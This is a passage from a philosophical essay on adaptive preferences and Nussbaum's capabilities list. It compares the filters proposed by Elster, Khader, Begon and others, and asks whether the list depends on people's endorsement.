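Elster's account also discounts too few preferences. The women of Andhra Pradesh had never had electricity or a bus service, so they had no earlier wish to downgrade. It would miss people who adapt knowingly as well. Sen wrote about beggars and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering so that they can carry on. Begon points out that such people often work hard at not minding and are not fooling themselves.

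The philosopher Ben Colburn proposes that a preference is suspect when its cause has to stay hidden in order to work. One can test this by telling the person the cause and asking whether she could accept it as her reason. A man who gave up basketball because he was too short can accept that reason and keep his present career. In Begon's contrasting example, a woman gave up science because a sexist teacher quietly undermined her. She does not believe that women are unsuited to science, so once she knows the cause, she has to find a different reason or reconsider her choice.

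This test handles the opera singer and the basketball player well, but it doesn't count preferences as adaptive when the person has accepted a whole set of oppressive beliefs. If a woman who thinks that politics is for men learns that her upbringing taught her to stay out of it, she will be grateful for that upbringing. Begon adds an example of two preferences that are formed in the same way and differ only in content. Most people would be suspicious of a woman's unconsidered preference to undergo female genital cutting, but not of an equally unconsidered preference to avoid it.

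### Nussbaum: what the preference is for

Nussbaum tests preferences against her list of central capabilities. A habituated preference against an item on the list, such as literacy or equal political rights, does not count when a society chooses its basic principles, but an equally habituated preference for the item does. By this test, the SEWA videos improved what women wanted, whereas videos that taught them to stay indoors would have made it worse. The short man's preference also passes, because basketball stardom is not on the list.

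The filter applies only to choosing principles. Nussbaum does not want a government to overrule people's decisions about their own lives, even mistaken ones, unless those decisions harm others. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked Khala to support compulsory veiling for all Pakistani women, she strongly opposed it. Khala's wish to wear a veil concerned how she would use her own freedom, whereas Nussbaum would discount a wish to take that freedom away from other women.

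A critic might call it colonial to tell a subordinated group that its preferences are adaptive. Nussbaum replies with the example of Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote from a British prison that Indians had acquired the mentality of a good country-house servant, whose highest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. Nehru made this diagnosis part of his case for independence, which shows that such a diagnosis can help the people it describes. But he was writing about his own people and said "we", so his example is a weaker defence of an outsider who says the same about them.

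Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum never states in general terms what makes a preference adaptive. On a broad reading, anyone who fails to value a capability on Nussbaum's list has an adaptive preference. Her examples suggest a narrower reading, on which the failure must also result from unjust deprivation.

The two readings differ over a well-educated citizen who has always been able to vote and concludes, after years of thought, that nobody needs a guaranteed vote. On the broad reading, her view does not count. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes her. It should let her live by her convictions, and it should recognise them as worth something even when they conflict with the list. Nussbaum's approach provides the first, since nobody will make her vote, but Terlazzo argues that it fails to provide the second.

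### Khader: flourishing and deliberation

The philosopher Serene Khader wrote her 2011 book on adaptive preferences mainly with poor women in the global South in mind, and included advice for the development workers who try to help them. She defines an adaptive preference as one that meets three conditions.

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
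3. We believe that the person might give it up after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

A preference is adaptive only if all three conditions hold. In Begon's illustration, an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango is not adaptive, because it does her no harm, even though she formed it in bad circumstances. Someone with a comfortable life who takes up a dangerous sport doesn't have an adaptive preference either. The preference threatens her flourishing, but she formed it in good circumstances.

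Khader keeps her idea of flourishing deliberately vague so that people from different cultures can accept it. Development workers then fill in the details by discussing with the women affected what flourishing would mean in their lives and how their conditions should change. Khader calls this deliberative perfectionism. It produces a shared plan for change, whereas Elster and Nussbaum end by judging whether a preference counts.

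Khader warns development workers against three mistakes. One, which she calls "psychologizing the structural", is to treat a choice as showing what someone really wants when the person is only making the best of bad options. Baber makes a similar point about Jayamma, who took the best job she thought she could get.

Another mistake is to overlook a trade-off between different parts of flourishing. Khader's example is a woman who risks infection with HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. She may value her health a great deal but fear that she would lose her income or be beaten if she refused. If so, a safe place to live and some money of her own would help her more than a leaflet about HIV. A health worker who overlooked the trade-off might conclude that she does not value her health, or that she needs lessons in standing up for herself.

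The last mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation. A visitor who sees three generations sharing one room may assume that they lack privacy and would prefer to live apart, but could learn by asking that the family regards living together as part of a good life.

Khader also argues that people with adaptive preferences usually fail to want what is good for them in some areas of life but resist in others, and that a development worker can build on the resistance. A woman who accepts that she should eat last may still hide money from her husband to pay for her daughter's schooling.

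The weakest part of the definition is its third condition, because it depends on a forecast. Until a woman has lived in better conditions, nobody knows whether she would keep her preference, and a confident development worker will expect her to give it up. Deliberation is supposed to correct for this, but it takes place between a woman who needs help and someone who controls a budget, so she has a reason to agree. Khader admits that people who still do not prefer flourishing after deliberation are hard cases for her. The wife who risks HIV is a different problem. If she is choosing sensibly between bad options, her preferences seem sound, and it is unclear why one would call them adaptive. Khader advises changing the conditions in such cases and leaving the preference alone, which is right whatever one calls the preference. Terlazzo thinks her criticism of Nussbaum also applies to Khader,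 since Khader too begins with a view of what is good for people.

### Begon: what the person has had

Begon thinks the word "adaptive" has covered two kinds of preference. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), she distinguishes preferences that mislead us about a person's well-being from those that mislead us about what justice entitles people to. The first kind usually comes from a fault in the person's thinking, and she would be better off if she changed the preference and got what she then wanted. The second kind can be perfectly rational.

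| Case | Does the preference mislead about well-being? | Does it mislead about entitlements? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostage with Stockholm syndrome, who does not want to leave her captor | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who decides that the grapes are sour | Yes | No, because nobody owes him grapes |
| A Bengal widow who is content to go hungry so that her children can eat | No, given her circumstances | Yes |
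| A person who wants enough food, or wants to be free from captivity | No | No |

The widow is the most important case for the argument. She may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to look after her when she is old. Her preference is then a good guide to her interests in a bad situation, but it is no reason to spend less on widows' health care. A welfarist cannot say both, because for a welfarist a person's interests determine what others owe her. Begon can, and so can set the widow's contentment aside without calling the widow irrational.

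Begon's own filter applies to a person's view that a certain capability is not necessary for a decent life. Begon asks whether the person had that capability, at least up to the threshold, when she formed the view. If she did not, a society should leave her view out when it decides which capabilities everyone should have, though she remains free to live by it.

Two people may both want a life without material comforts. One entered a religious order after considering other careers, well informed and under no pressure. The other is a woman in a patriarchal society who has never had anything of her own. A test based solely on what people want cannot distinguish these preferences. Begon trusts only the first, because that person had alternatives.

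The threshold in this test changes over time. People in the sixteenth century could not reasonably expect modern medicine. Begon holds that if their health care was adequate by the standards of their time, their views about it were reliable for that period. A twentieth-century widow with equally poor health had a claim to better, so her low expectations were not a reliable guide to what her contemporaries should have.

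In her later work, Begon describes three ways in which a rational preference can mislead about entitlements. Her examples all concern disabled people.

- A man keeps losing jobs to less qualified applicants who are not disabled. He decides to put his energy into friends and hobbies, and knows why he has done so.
- A student turns down a university place because the university treats disabled students badly. She would go if it treated them well, so her choice is misleading but her underlying preference is not.
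- Another student believes that university is "not for people like them", and everything else she believes about herself agrees with this.

None of these three people is making an error in reasoning, but a government should not conclude that disabled people do not need jobs or degrees, or that these three gave them up voluntarily.

The exposure test needs to be more precise. Begon sometimes describes an unreliable view as one that a person formed while lacking a capability, and sometimes as the view of a person who has never experienced it. These descriptions give different results for anyone who had a capability and lost it. A man might live freely until he is thirty, spend twenty years in prison, and then say that freedom does not matter much. He has experienced freedom, but he formed his opinion without it. Begon's treatment of the hostage suggests that she would set his view aside, since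 the hostage was also free before the kidnapping. The test should therefore be whether the person had the capability when she formed her view.

A person can also have an opportunity that she cannot imagine taking. A woman may be legally and practically free to work, but have grown up among adults who all treated a working wife as a disgrace. Terlazzo's own proposal, as Begon describes it, addresses this by requiring that people reflect on their preferences while they have valuable alternatives that are "live", meaning that they can see themselves choosing them. This requirement is useful, but it is much harder to check whether an alternative is live than whether someone has ever had a job.

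### Barnes's objection from disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that the capabilities approach is wrong about disabled people who like their lives. According to Begon, Barnes thinks the approach counts a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, such as bodily health, which implies that a disabled life is worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability. A disabled person who prefers her own life would then be preferring something she should not, and Nussbaum's filter would exclude her opinion.

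Many disabled people would lose their say this way. Some refuse cures, and some march in Disability Pride parades. Begon cites growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Lucas's surveys suggest otherwise for people who become disabled. Whatever the averages, Barnes's objection requires only that many disabled people value their lives and that the filter would treat this as a coping mechanism. The filter would also exclude the people who know most about living with a disability.

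Barnes first suggested trusting preferences that come from facts about who a person is, such as her sex, her sexuality or a disability, and distrusting those that come from social wrongs such as abuse. Later she suggested distrusting a preference that conflicts with the rest of a person's life, as when a battered woman says she wants to stay in the relationship but lives in constant fear. Begon replies that a woman who has absorbed everyday sexism may feel no such conflict, and that people can be anxious about things they are right to want.

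Begon argues that the main objection misreads the list. She distinguishes two groups of impairments. Those in the first, which includes deafness, blindness, restricted mobility and short stature, deprive people of central capabilities mainly because of how other people have arranged things. For example, a school may neglect sign language and the rest of deaf children's education to teach them to lip-read and speak. Without such barriers, a deaf person can have every capability on the list. The list mentions the use of the senses, but Begon sees no reason why this must mean all five. She takes from Barnes a passage in which Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, describes a rich world of touch and tells sighted readers that they "do not realise how many things are tangible". A deaf woman who prefers her life rejects nothing on the list, so her opinion passes both Nussbaum's filter and Begon's.

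Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because no change in society would restore what the person has lost. Even if someone with chronic pain said that freedom from pain was unimportant for everyone, Begon would keep it on the list. She thinks few people with these conditions would say so, and she still regards them as authorities on their own lives.

This answers Barnes for most of the people she has in mind, but it has drawbacks. Begon accepts that if society removed every barrier that deaf people face, nobody would owe them a cure for deafness, just as nobody owes an ugly person beauty. Some deaf people would welcome that conclusion and others would object. The exposure test is also one-sided, because it discounts people who reject a capability they have never had, but not hearing people who have never been deaf and are sure that deafness is a tragedy. And while the opinion of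 a woman whom employers have shut out can count once she has held a job, a person born with severe paralysis may never qualify to give an opinion on mobility.

### The circle

Begon also finds Nussbaum's filter circular. The list of capabilities is supposed to reflect what people with reliable preferences would agree on, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list.

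Nussbaum's filter would produce unanimous support for any list of capabilities, so the agreement is no evidence that the list is right. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether everyone should have the capability to vote, and 70 say yes. If voting is already on the list, the filter removes the 30 who say no, and everyone who remains agrees. If the list included the capability to own a horse, which only 5 of the 100 support, the filter would remove the other 95 and again leave only people who agree.

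Nussbaum can partly answer the charge of circularity. She supports her list primarily with an argument about human dignity, which the charge does not affect, and gives agreement only a supporting role. She also says that the desires worth consulting are those people form when they are safe, informed and free from intimidation. Someone could meet those conditions and still reject an item on the list. If Nussbaum relied on this test alone, she would avoid the circularity, but she would have to give up her rule that preferences against listed items do not count.

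The exposure test does better on the same figures. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who reject voting have never been able to vote. Leaving them out gives 70 in favour and 10 against, or 87.5 per cent support. Suppose also that only 15 of the 95 who reject horse ownership have had the chance to own a horse. Leaving out the other 80 gives 5 in favour and 15 against, or 25 per cent support. Voting stays on the list and horse ownership comes off, which shows that the test can reject an item and that agreement is therefore some evidence for the items that pass.

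One difficulty with Begon's rule is that it excludes only people who *reject* a capability without having had it. Suppose 70 people support voting, 40 of whom have never been able to vote, and 10 people who have been able to vote reject it. Her rule would count all 70 supporters, putting support at 87.5 per cent. Treating both sides alike would leave 30 in favour and 10 against, and support would fall to 75 per cent.

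The second difficulty is which capabilities a person must have had for their preferences to count as reliable. If they need only the capability in dispute, the test doesn't require a list. But Begon also says that people's preferences are reliable when they have the central capabilities "as currently defined", and this does require a list. The current list would then help determine who revises it. Begon would still depend on the list less than Nussbaum does, since these people may vote to remove an item.

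Third, having a capability can change what a person thinks of it. Schools teach children to read and also teach them that reading matters, so adults who went to school may value literacy partly because they have adapted to having it. The exposure test therefore does not give a neutral assessment of the list of capabilities. It does avoid vicious circularity, because these adults' agreement is still much better evidence than the agreement of people chosen because they agree.

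### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The word "preference" hides differences that matter to anyone who wants to help. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), which broadly supports Khader's approach, proposes replacing it with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". This is meant to prevent inappropriate intervention and to take account of the burdens that change places on people.

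Consider a woman who always eats last, after the rest of her family, and often goes hungry. There are at least four possible explanations.

- She has an adapted belief. She thinks that women need much less food than men, and a nurse can tell her that this is wrong.
- She has made an adapted choice. She knows that she needs more food, but her husband beats her if there is not enough for him. She needs protection and a larger food supply, and has nothing to learn from the nurse.
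- She has an adapted desire. After years of small meals she no longer has much appetite, which may return if she eats regularly.
- She has an adapted value. She believes that a good mother eats last.

Changing a value is likely to be the hardest on her. She may have admired her own mother for eating last and taught her daughters to do the same, and her neighbours may respect her for it. If she gives the value up, she may have to conclude that years of hunger served no purpose. A development worker should therefore check the other three explanations first. Even if the woman holds the value, the worker may not need to challenge it, because she can eat last and still eat well if the family has enough food.

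Begon similarly concludes that improving a person's options may be enough when her reasoning is sound and her options are bad. If she is also deceiving herself, she may need discussion and consciousness-raising as well.

It can be hard to tell whether custom has distorted a person's values or only their choices. Nussbaum discusses "Haimanti", a 1913 story by Rabindranath Tagore. A young husband loves his wife, respects her mind, and sees that his family's cruelty is making her ill. He need only take her away, but his father forbids it. He obeys, and she dies. Nussbaum thinks it flatters him to say that his values were sound and custom distorted only his choice, because the habit of obedience is as much a part of him as the love. Elster's contrast between adaptive and autonomous preferences suggests that a person's real preferences lie underneath the adapted ones, but this man may have no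 such underlying preferences.

### Three cases

The table below applies the filters to three people. The first is the short man who lost his childhood wish to be a basketball star without noticing why. The second is a monk who had money, an education and other careers open to him, and chose poverty after long thought. The third is a woman whose community has never let women own property. She has never wanted any and thinks women do not need it.

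| Filter | The short man | The monk | The woman without property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: how did the preference form? | Adaptive. He lost the wish because it was out of reach. | Not adaptive. He planned the change and could have done otherwise. | Unclear. She never wanted property, so this is not sour grapes, but she was not free to own any. |
| Nussbaum: is it against a listed capability? | It counts, because basketball stardom is not on the list. | His choice of poverty is his own affair. If he also thinks that nobody needs the right to own property, that view does not count on the broad reading. | It does not count, because holding property is on the list. |
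| Khader: does it harm basic flourishing, did it form in bad conditions, and might it change in better ones? | Not adaptive. He can flourish without basketball. | Not adaptive. Poverty may harm him, but he chose it in good conditions. | Probably adaptive, if the lack of property harms her and she might change her mind. A development worker should talk to her before deciding. |
| Begon: did the person have the capability when forming the view? | The question does not arise, because nobody owes him a basketball career. | Yes. His view counts, even if he thinks that nobody needs the right to own property. | No. Her view does not count as evidence about entitlements, though it may be a good guide to her interests as things stand. |

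## Whether the capability list itself depends on endorsement

A woman without property falls below one of Nussbaum's thresholds whether or not she wants any, because holding property is on the list. Property had only a small place in early versions, but Nussbaum gave it more room after women in India told her how much owning land and inheriting on the same terms as men mattered to them. A woman who does not want property is therefore judged by an item that became more prominent because other women wanted it.

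A standard is endorsement-independent if its assessment of people's condition does not change merely because they approve of that condition. The capabilities approach is endorsement-independent for a single villager, since the list of capabilities comes from elsewhere and her approval does not alter it. Whether the approach is also endorsement-independent for a whole population depends on where the list gets its authority.

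### From dignity to a list

Nussbaum begins with an intuition about human worth. She compares it to what an audience feels at a tragedy, when it is horrible to watch bad luck crush a person and wonderful to see that it has not crushed everything in them. She then asks what a life worthy of such a being would have to include. A life without enough food falls short, and in her view so does one with no chance to think about how to live it.

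Claassen and Düwell (2013) object in *The Foundations of Capability Theory* that the idea of a dignified human life cannot determine which capabilities belong on the list. Two readers can share that intuition and still disagree about whether a life without animals or games is dignified. Claassen and Düwell draw on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who derived rights from what anyone needs in order to act at all. A list built this way would depend less on particular tastes, since a person who wants anything needs to be able to act, but it might also be shorter than Nussbaum's.

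Nussbaum tests the intuition by reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and considered judgements to one another until they fit. For example, she argues against welfarism that if people need only what they want, the women of Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until a government programme led them to ask for it. She is surer that they already needed it than she is of the principle, so she rejects the principle. In another case she might have to revise the judgement instead. She regards the work as unfinished, and perhaps unfinishable, because it requires comparing the list in detail with its rivals.

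Some philosophers prefer to design a fair procedure and accept whatever it produces. Jürgen Habermas, for instance, justifies women's rights against various abuses as preconditions for taking part in politics. Nussbaum thinks this gets the order of justification wrong, because a husband who beats his wife wrongs her even if she can still take part in politics. She trusts her intuitions about the central capabilities at least as much as her intuitions about what makes a procedure good.

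### What informed desire adds

Nussbaum brings in people's wishes at the next step, first as evidence. She wants people from many cultures to discuss the list as equals, well informed and free from fear and want, so that they can criticise their own traditions. If they agree that they would choose the list, this suggests that it could win an overlapping consensus, meaning agreement on political principles among people who hold different conceptions of the good, each for their own reasons. Such discussions can also reveal something a philosopher has overlooked. Nussbaum changed her list after academic meetings and conversations in women's groups that tried to meet these conditions. She writes that we would not count property rights, or the right to seek work, as central goods unless we heard women say so.

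Informed desire also gives the list what Nussbaum calls ancillary support, which adds to a justification that rests mainly on dignity. Part of this support comes from stability. She thinks a political conception is hard to justify if people will not go on accepting it, and she wants them to accept it because they believe in it, not as a truce that each side keeps only while it is convenient.

The rest of the support comes from respect. Nussbaum sees desire as an intelligent part of a person that reaches out for what seems good, and she holds that politics should come from people and what matters to them. The fact that people everywhere want play, intimacy and some control over their surroundings is therefore a reason to secure these things for them, in addition to whatever makes the things good. She disagrees here with the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who argued that desire matters to an account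 of the good life in only two ways: satisfying a desire may bring pleasure, and a desire may point to something whose value we can then establish on other grounds, after which it no longer matters who wanted it.

Nussbaum acknowledges that if the great majority of people, over a long time, did not want the central capabilities, there might still be arguments that the capabilities were good for them, but "one very important political reason would be lost". The list would then have less support, though she does not say that it would have too little. In a later reply, which Begon quotes in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, she writes that the independent moral argument "must take priority" over desire. When the two conflict, she is willing to say that the majority wants the wrong thing.

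### Property and nature

People's desires influenced two changes to Nussbaum's list. One concerned property, which she originally treated as only a means of living as one chooses. At the American law school where she taught, the people who talked most about property rights were usually attacking the redistribution of wealth, and she came to associate the subject with them. In India she found poor women who cared intensely about having land in their own names. She concluded that her thinking had been muddled, and that property helps a woman to bargain and to develop a sense of who she is.

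The change did not commit her to the position she had disliked. She says the revised item supports land reform in West Bengal, where wealthy people lost their second homes, and in Kerala, where the state gave citizens private rights to former government land.

Nussbaum had evidence beyond the women's wishes. A woman whom custom has kept from owning land has no experience of owning it, so her wanting it proves little by itself. But the women's wishes led Nussbaum to reconsider what property does for people, which she might not have done if they had stayed silent. The reasons she found can persuade someone who has never met the women.

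Nussbaum's first draft of the list left out living in relation to animals and the natural world. Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on adding it, saying that no life could be truly human for them without it. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item a romantic flourish when people were suffering. Other critics objected that the list included animals only through their relationship to humans. Nussbaum admits that there is no international consensus on this item. She also thinks that people who get used to living close to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. All this lowers her confidence in the item, but she still believes it belongs, and it remained on the 2003 list.

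Nussbaum gave property a more prominent place on the list because people wanted it, but she kept nature on the list even though people did not agree in wanting it. If the list simply recorded what people want, she would have removed nature. She seems to treat desire as evidence that can be outweighed, and she decides when it is.

### Why people do not go back

According to Nussbaum, people who gain a central capability do not want to lose it. Women who learn to read take pleasure in it and would not choose to be illiterate again, and she says the same of health, sanitation, political liberty and learning to stand up to a violent husband. Even Jayamma, whose life has changed least, has begun to demand things from the government and the health service. Nussbaum thinks none of these changes could plausibly happen in reverse. In Elster's terms, the women have learned something, and people seldom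 unlearn what they have learned.

Nussbaum's argument about stability depends on the claim that people move towards the central capabilities when they can and never willingly move away. If wanting to read were only a habit, a government could close the schools, wait a generation, and rule a population that was content without them. Support for the list would then be no firmer than support for whatever replaced it. But if the claim is true, the list has an advantage over its rivals. Nussbaum infers from it that regimes that thwart these capabilities are likely to be unstable.

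Some women leave paid work and return to a traditional life at home. Nussbaum replies that they have changed how they live but kept the right to choose. A real counterexample would be women who had experienced all the central capabilities and decided, fully informed and unafraid, to deny them politically to every woman. She thinks such women would be far harder to find.

Nearly all of Nussbaum's evidence, however, concerns people who have gained something, and the claim is equally about people who lose it. In Lucas's surveys, people who became disabled stayed less satisfied for years. This suggests that some losses continue to hurt, but it is little evidence about losing the vote or the habit of reading. Nussbaum also concedes that her focus on women in self-help groups has given the subject an optimistic slant. A woman who tried such a group and preferred her old life would probably not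 have been there to talk to Nussbaum. The endowment effect, which Sunstein cited against welfarism, also makes people reluctant to give up what they already have, so their reluctance does not prove that it was worth having.

The claim about unstable regimes is weaker still, because feudalism lasted for centuries and the subordination of women has lasted longer. People who would hate to return to an earlier condition may still be unable to improve the one they are in.

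Nussbaum herself raises another difficulty. Her examples concern what women come to want for themselves, but a stable consensus also requires men to accept women as equals. The husband in Tagore's "Haimanti" saw his wife's worth and still let her die. Nussbaum expects that many powerful people in the first generation will accept equality only as a truce. She therefore judges stability over several generations, and cites the Nordic countries as evidence that men can grow up to endorse equality.

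This is a sensible prediction, but as a justification it is open to Sunstein's charge of circularity, because the men who eventually endorse the list will have gone to schools that taught them to endorse it.

### If desires were adaptive "through and through"

Nussbaum raises this objection herself. Fashion, deprivation and power easily manipulate what people want, so the desires a political scheme had formed might be used to justify it. Appealing to respect would not help if people's desires merely reflected the conditions, just or unjust, in which they lived. She says this would be a powerful objection if desires really were "adaptive through and through".

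She denies that they are. She thinks the structure of the human personality is partly independent of culture. She quotes the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument can convince a hungry and thirsty person that they are neither. In her view, the desires for food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason are relatively permanent, and culture can blunt them but not remove them altogether. She does not take every permanent desire as a guide, since aggression may be as deeply rooted as hunger. She therefore trusts desire only "a little bit" and relies mainly on the argument from dignity.

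Her answer is convincing about hunger but harder to extend to the rest of the list, because people don't feel the lack of most central capabilities, such as voting, the way they feel the lack of food. Even for food the protection is limited, since the women of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and did not think that they were. They may have felt hungry every day, but they could not have learned from hunger alone that other people ate more or that they had a claim to more.

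Permanent desires are also mostly desires for oneself. Discussing Tagore's husband, Nussbaum grants that people may have a fixed wish for food, shelter, stability and "perhaps even liberty" of their own, while habit alone may govern their relations with others. But the list is about what everyone should have. A population could keep all its natural desires and still stop believing that other people are entitled to satisfy theirs.

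If she is right about human nature, no change in culture could entirely remove the support for some items on the list. That support is strongest for life and bodily health. It is weaker for practical reason because, although she can point to a lasting desire to use one's mind, people who hardly ever use theirs to question their own plans may not notice what they are missing. Living with nature has almost no such support, by her own account.

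### Jaggar's charge

The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar (2006) argues in *Reasoning about well-being* that the method rests on the philosopher's authority. Reflective equilibrium shows at most that a set of convictions is consistent, and people who start from different convictions may reach a different but equally consistent set. If the philosopher also decides which desires are informed and which are corrupt, she can exclude people who disagree with her before their views are counted. The people she consults help her discover capabilities but have little say in whether the list is justified.

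Jaggar also doubts the evidence that people agree on the list, because Nussbaum had held few long conversations with non-Western people outside universities and aid organisations. Most participants at the larger meetings were Westerners, and Nussbaum reported what others thought in her own words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaggar calls the result illiberal and neo-colonial because people with power still decide what other people's opinions are worth, and the method doesn't make them examine their own.

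The property revision is a partial reply, because Nussbaum listened to poor women and decided that she had been wrong. But nobody could have made her do so. An Indian woman who wanted a different item removed would have had to persuade Nussbaum, who could keep the item without her agreement.

A better reply is that a claim can be justified before most people accept it. Nussbaum cites the demands of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists, which had good arguments behind them long before they had majority support. Anyone can examine those arguments, whoever makes them. Jaggar would presumably agree about these examples, but they do not show which of today's unpopular claims are also justified.

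Nussbaum could also stop appealing to agreement. Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, contrasts a list justified by the expectation that people will endorse it with one justified by the value of the capabilities themselves. The second justification would hold however public opinion changed. But Nussbaum would lose her reason for caring that the women of Andhra Pradesh were glad of their clean water, and she would not have answered Jaggar's complaint about who judges what is valuable.

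Jaggar does not reject the capabilities, but she wants their main justification to come from discourse ethics. This theory, associated above all with Habermas, holds that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion among equals. Kleist (2013) develops her proposal in *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory*. The justification must leave the list open to revision and make those who write it self-critical, and Kleist thinks that dialogue under the right conditions is more likely to achieve this than one philosopher's reflection. Kleist adds that taking part is likely to develop people's practical reason and affiliation, which are both on the list. The real-life example is SEWA, the association whose members made the videos.

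This would be an improvement where some people have no voice. A landless woman can tell a meeting things that a philosopher might not have guessed, and can object when someone misreports her. But the proposal still needs an account of what makes a discussion free and equal, and any such account will use much of Nussbaum's list, such as education, safety from violence and equal respect. Discussion also corrects a mistake only if someone present doubts it. If everyone has come to want the same thing for the same bad reason, debating it under fair rules may only make them more confident that they are right to want it.

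### Leaving the list to public reasoning

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, also wants the public to choose the relevant capabilities in each context, and weigh them against one another, through discussion. He declines to supply a fixed list because people assess capabilities for different purposes, including measuring poverty and defining human rights, and each purpose may need a different selection. He thinks it would be a mistake to adopt one final list for every purpose, regardless of what people later come to understand.

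Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has changed it more than once. She and Sen disagree about whether a philosopher should propose a list to countries that have not accepted it. Nussbaum argues that Sen cannot consistently refuse to do so. If education for women is unjustified in a country merely because the country thinks so, she argues, then justification depends on subjective preferences, a standard Sen has opposed throughout his career.

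She also points out that the strength of people's wishes is a poor guide to what justice requires. Some motorcyclists would pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little to keep the vote, and some might want payment for using it. A list based on willingness to pay could therefore include the right to ride without a helmet and leave out the right to vote. Sen wants people to settle the matter by giving reasons, which can change what they want, rather than by adding up such sums.

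Sen's view faces a harder case when the reasoners have adapted, as Clark warned they might. Suppose the village of Ansa has 50 women and 50 men, and the women need permission to leave. The village meets to decide which capabilities to count. All 50 women say that being able to leave without permission is unimportant, and 40 of the men agree that nobody need guarantee it. The meeting votes 90 to 10 to remove free movement from the list. Before the vote, half the adults were below the threshold for free movement. Afterwards there is no threshold, so nobody is below it, though the women still need permission to leave.

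Begon's exposure test would not keep the item on the list. It excludes the women's votes, because they have never had the capability they reject, but it counts the men's, and the men vote against the item by four to one. The men have free movement and do not expect to lose it. A better procedure would ask them to vote on a rule that would also bind them, and some of the 40 would probably change their minds.

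Sen also wants public reasoning to include people from outside the community, who may notice what its members take for granted. A visitor from Brell, where 90 per cent of adults can leave freely, might ask the meeting why permission is necessary and who gives it. This is a good remedy for local adaptation, but it would not work if Brell had changed in the same way as Ansa, because its visitors would then find nothing odd about needing permission.

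### A list that follows expectations

Begon agrees with Sen that the list should be open to change. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* Begon calls it "contingent and changing", meaning that both the choice of capabilities and what it takes to have one can change. What people can reasonably expect of a good life varies with technology and social progress, so it would be pointless to say that everyone who ever lived was entitled to antibiotics. According to Begon, the content of the list depends on the reasonable expectations of those who formulate it.

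Whether the list is independent of endorsement depends on what "reasonable" means, because adaptation lowers expectations. An expectation might be reasonable because a society has the means to satisfy it. On this reading, people became entitled to antibiotics when the drugs could be made and distributed, and they would remain entitled even if everyone stopped hoping for them. But an expectation might also be reasonable because most people of the time would think so. On that reading, a general loss of hope would end the entitlement even if the drugs could still be made. Begon's comparison of the sixteenth century with the Bengal widows fits either reading, because in both periods people expected roughly the care that their society could provide. The list is independent of endorsement only on the first reading, where feasibility sets the standard.

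Begon also wants the list's justification to rest more on people's preferences than Nussbaum allows. This helps the exposure test avoid the circularity in Nussbaum's filter, but it also means that a change in preferences could remove a capability from the list. A population that is healthy, literate and free might come to reject practical reason because something has persuaded everyone that planning a life is a burden. They all had the capability when they formed this view, so none of their preferences is adaptive by Begon's test, and practical reason would be dropped from the list. Nussbaum's filter would keep it, at least for as long as someone still applied her list.

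### Three levels

An assessor who calls someone deprived relies on three judgements, and approval affects them differently.

| Level | What the judgement decides | If the deprived person approves of her condition | If everyone's values have changed, including those of the people who write the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict on a person | Whether she is below a threshold | No effect | No effect while the list and the thresholds stay the same |
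| The items on the list | Which capabilities everyone should have | Almost no effect | The item loses support for Nussbaum, and Sen's or Begon's procedure may remove it |
| The thresholds and their interpretation | How much is enough, and what counts as having the capability | Almost no effect | People can lower the requirement without changing a word of the list |

Of the three, the verdict on a person depends least on endorsement. Once there is a list with thresholds, whether a woman can read or reach a clinic is a question of fact, and neither her approval nor a whole population's changes the answer. Suppose the people who find planning their lives a burden hand the work to advisers they trust. If after some years they can no longer criticise a plan when asked, they have lost a capability, however pleased they are. If they can still do it but prefer not to, they have everything the list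 requires.

The items on the list are only partly independent of endorsement. Nussbaum's main argument does not rely on what people want, but it starts from convictions about dignity, which are those of whoever is making the argument. List-makers who had changed along with everyone else could follow the same steps, find nothing undignified in a life that others had planned, and arrive at nine capabilities that fitted their judgements as well as the ten fit Nussbaum's. She could say that they were mistaken, and she may be right that a lasting desire to use one's reason would eventually make them restless, but until that happened none of them would have grounds to say that the list was wrong.

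Thresholds and their interpretation are the most exposed, because Nussbaum deliberately leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislatures and courts. In Ansa, 55 per cent of adults cannot read a newspaper. Suppose that 90 per cent can read a price label. If the authorities define literacy as being able to read a price label, the share below the threshold falls from 55 to 10 per cent without anyone learning to read better. Officials could likewise count a person as reflecting critically on her life plan if she can choose between two plans that an adviser has drawn up. Almost everyone would then meet the thresholds, even though the list would still have all ten items.

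A list and thresholds written down before the change would help at the second and third levels, because later generations could measure themselves against a text that their own values had not shaped. In this respect, Nussbaum's practice of publishing a definite list has an advantage over Sen's refusal to fix one. But Sen's warning still applies, because an old list also preserves old mistakes. If someone in the 1990s had made one of Nussbaum's early versions permanent, it would have given little support to the women who wanted land.

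Her no-going-back test could help tell an improvement from a loss if someone asked people who had known both arrangements which they would keep. They would have to be able to answer freely, and someone would have to ask them within a few decades of the change, while they were still alive.

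## Whether a capability list imposes one conception of the good

Even a list written in advance has an author, and the people who live under it may ask why her view of what matters should govern them. Critics make this complaint in three forms. Suppose a regional government passes a law that lets the women of Ansa leave the village without permission.

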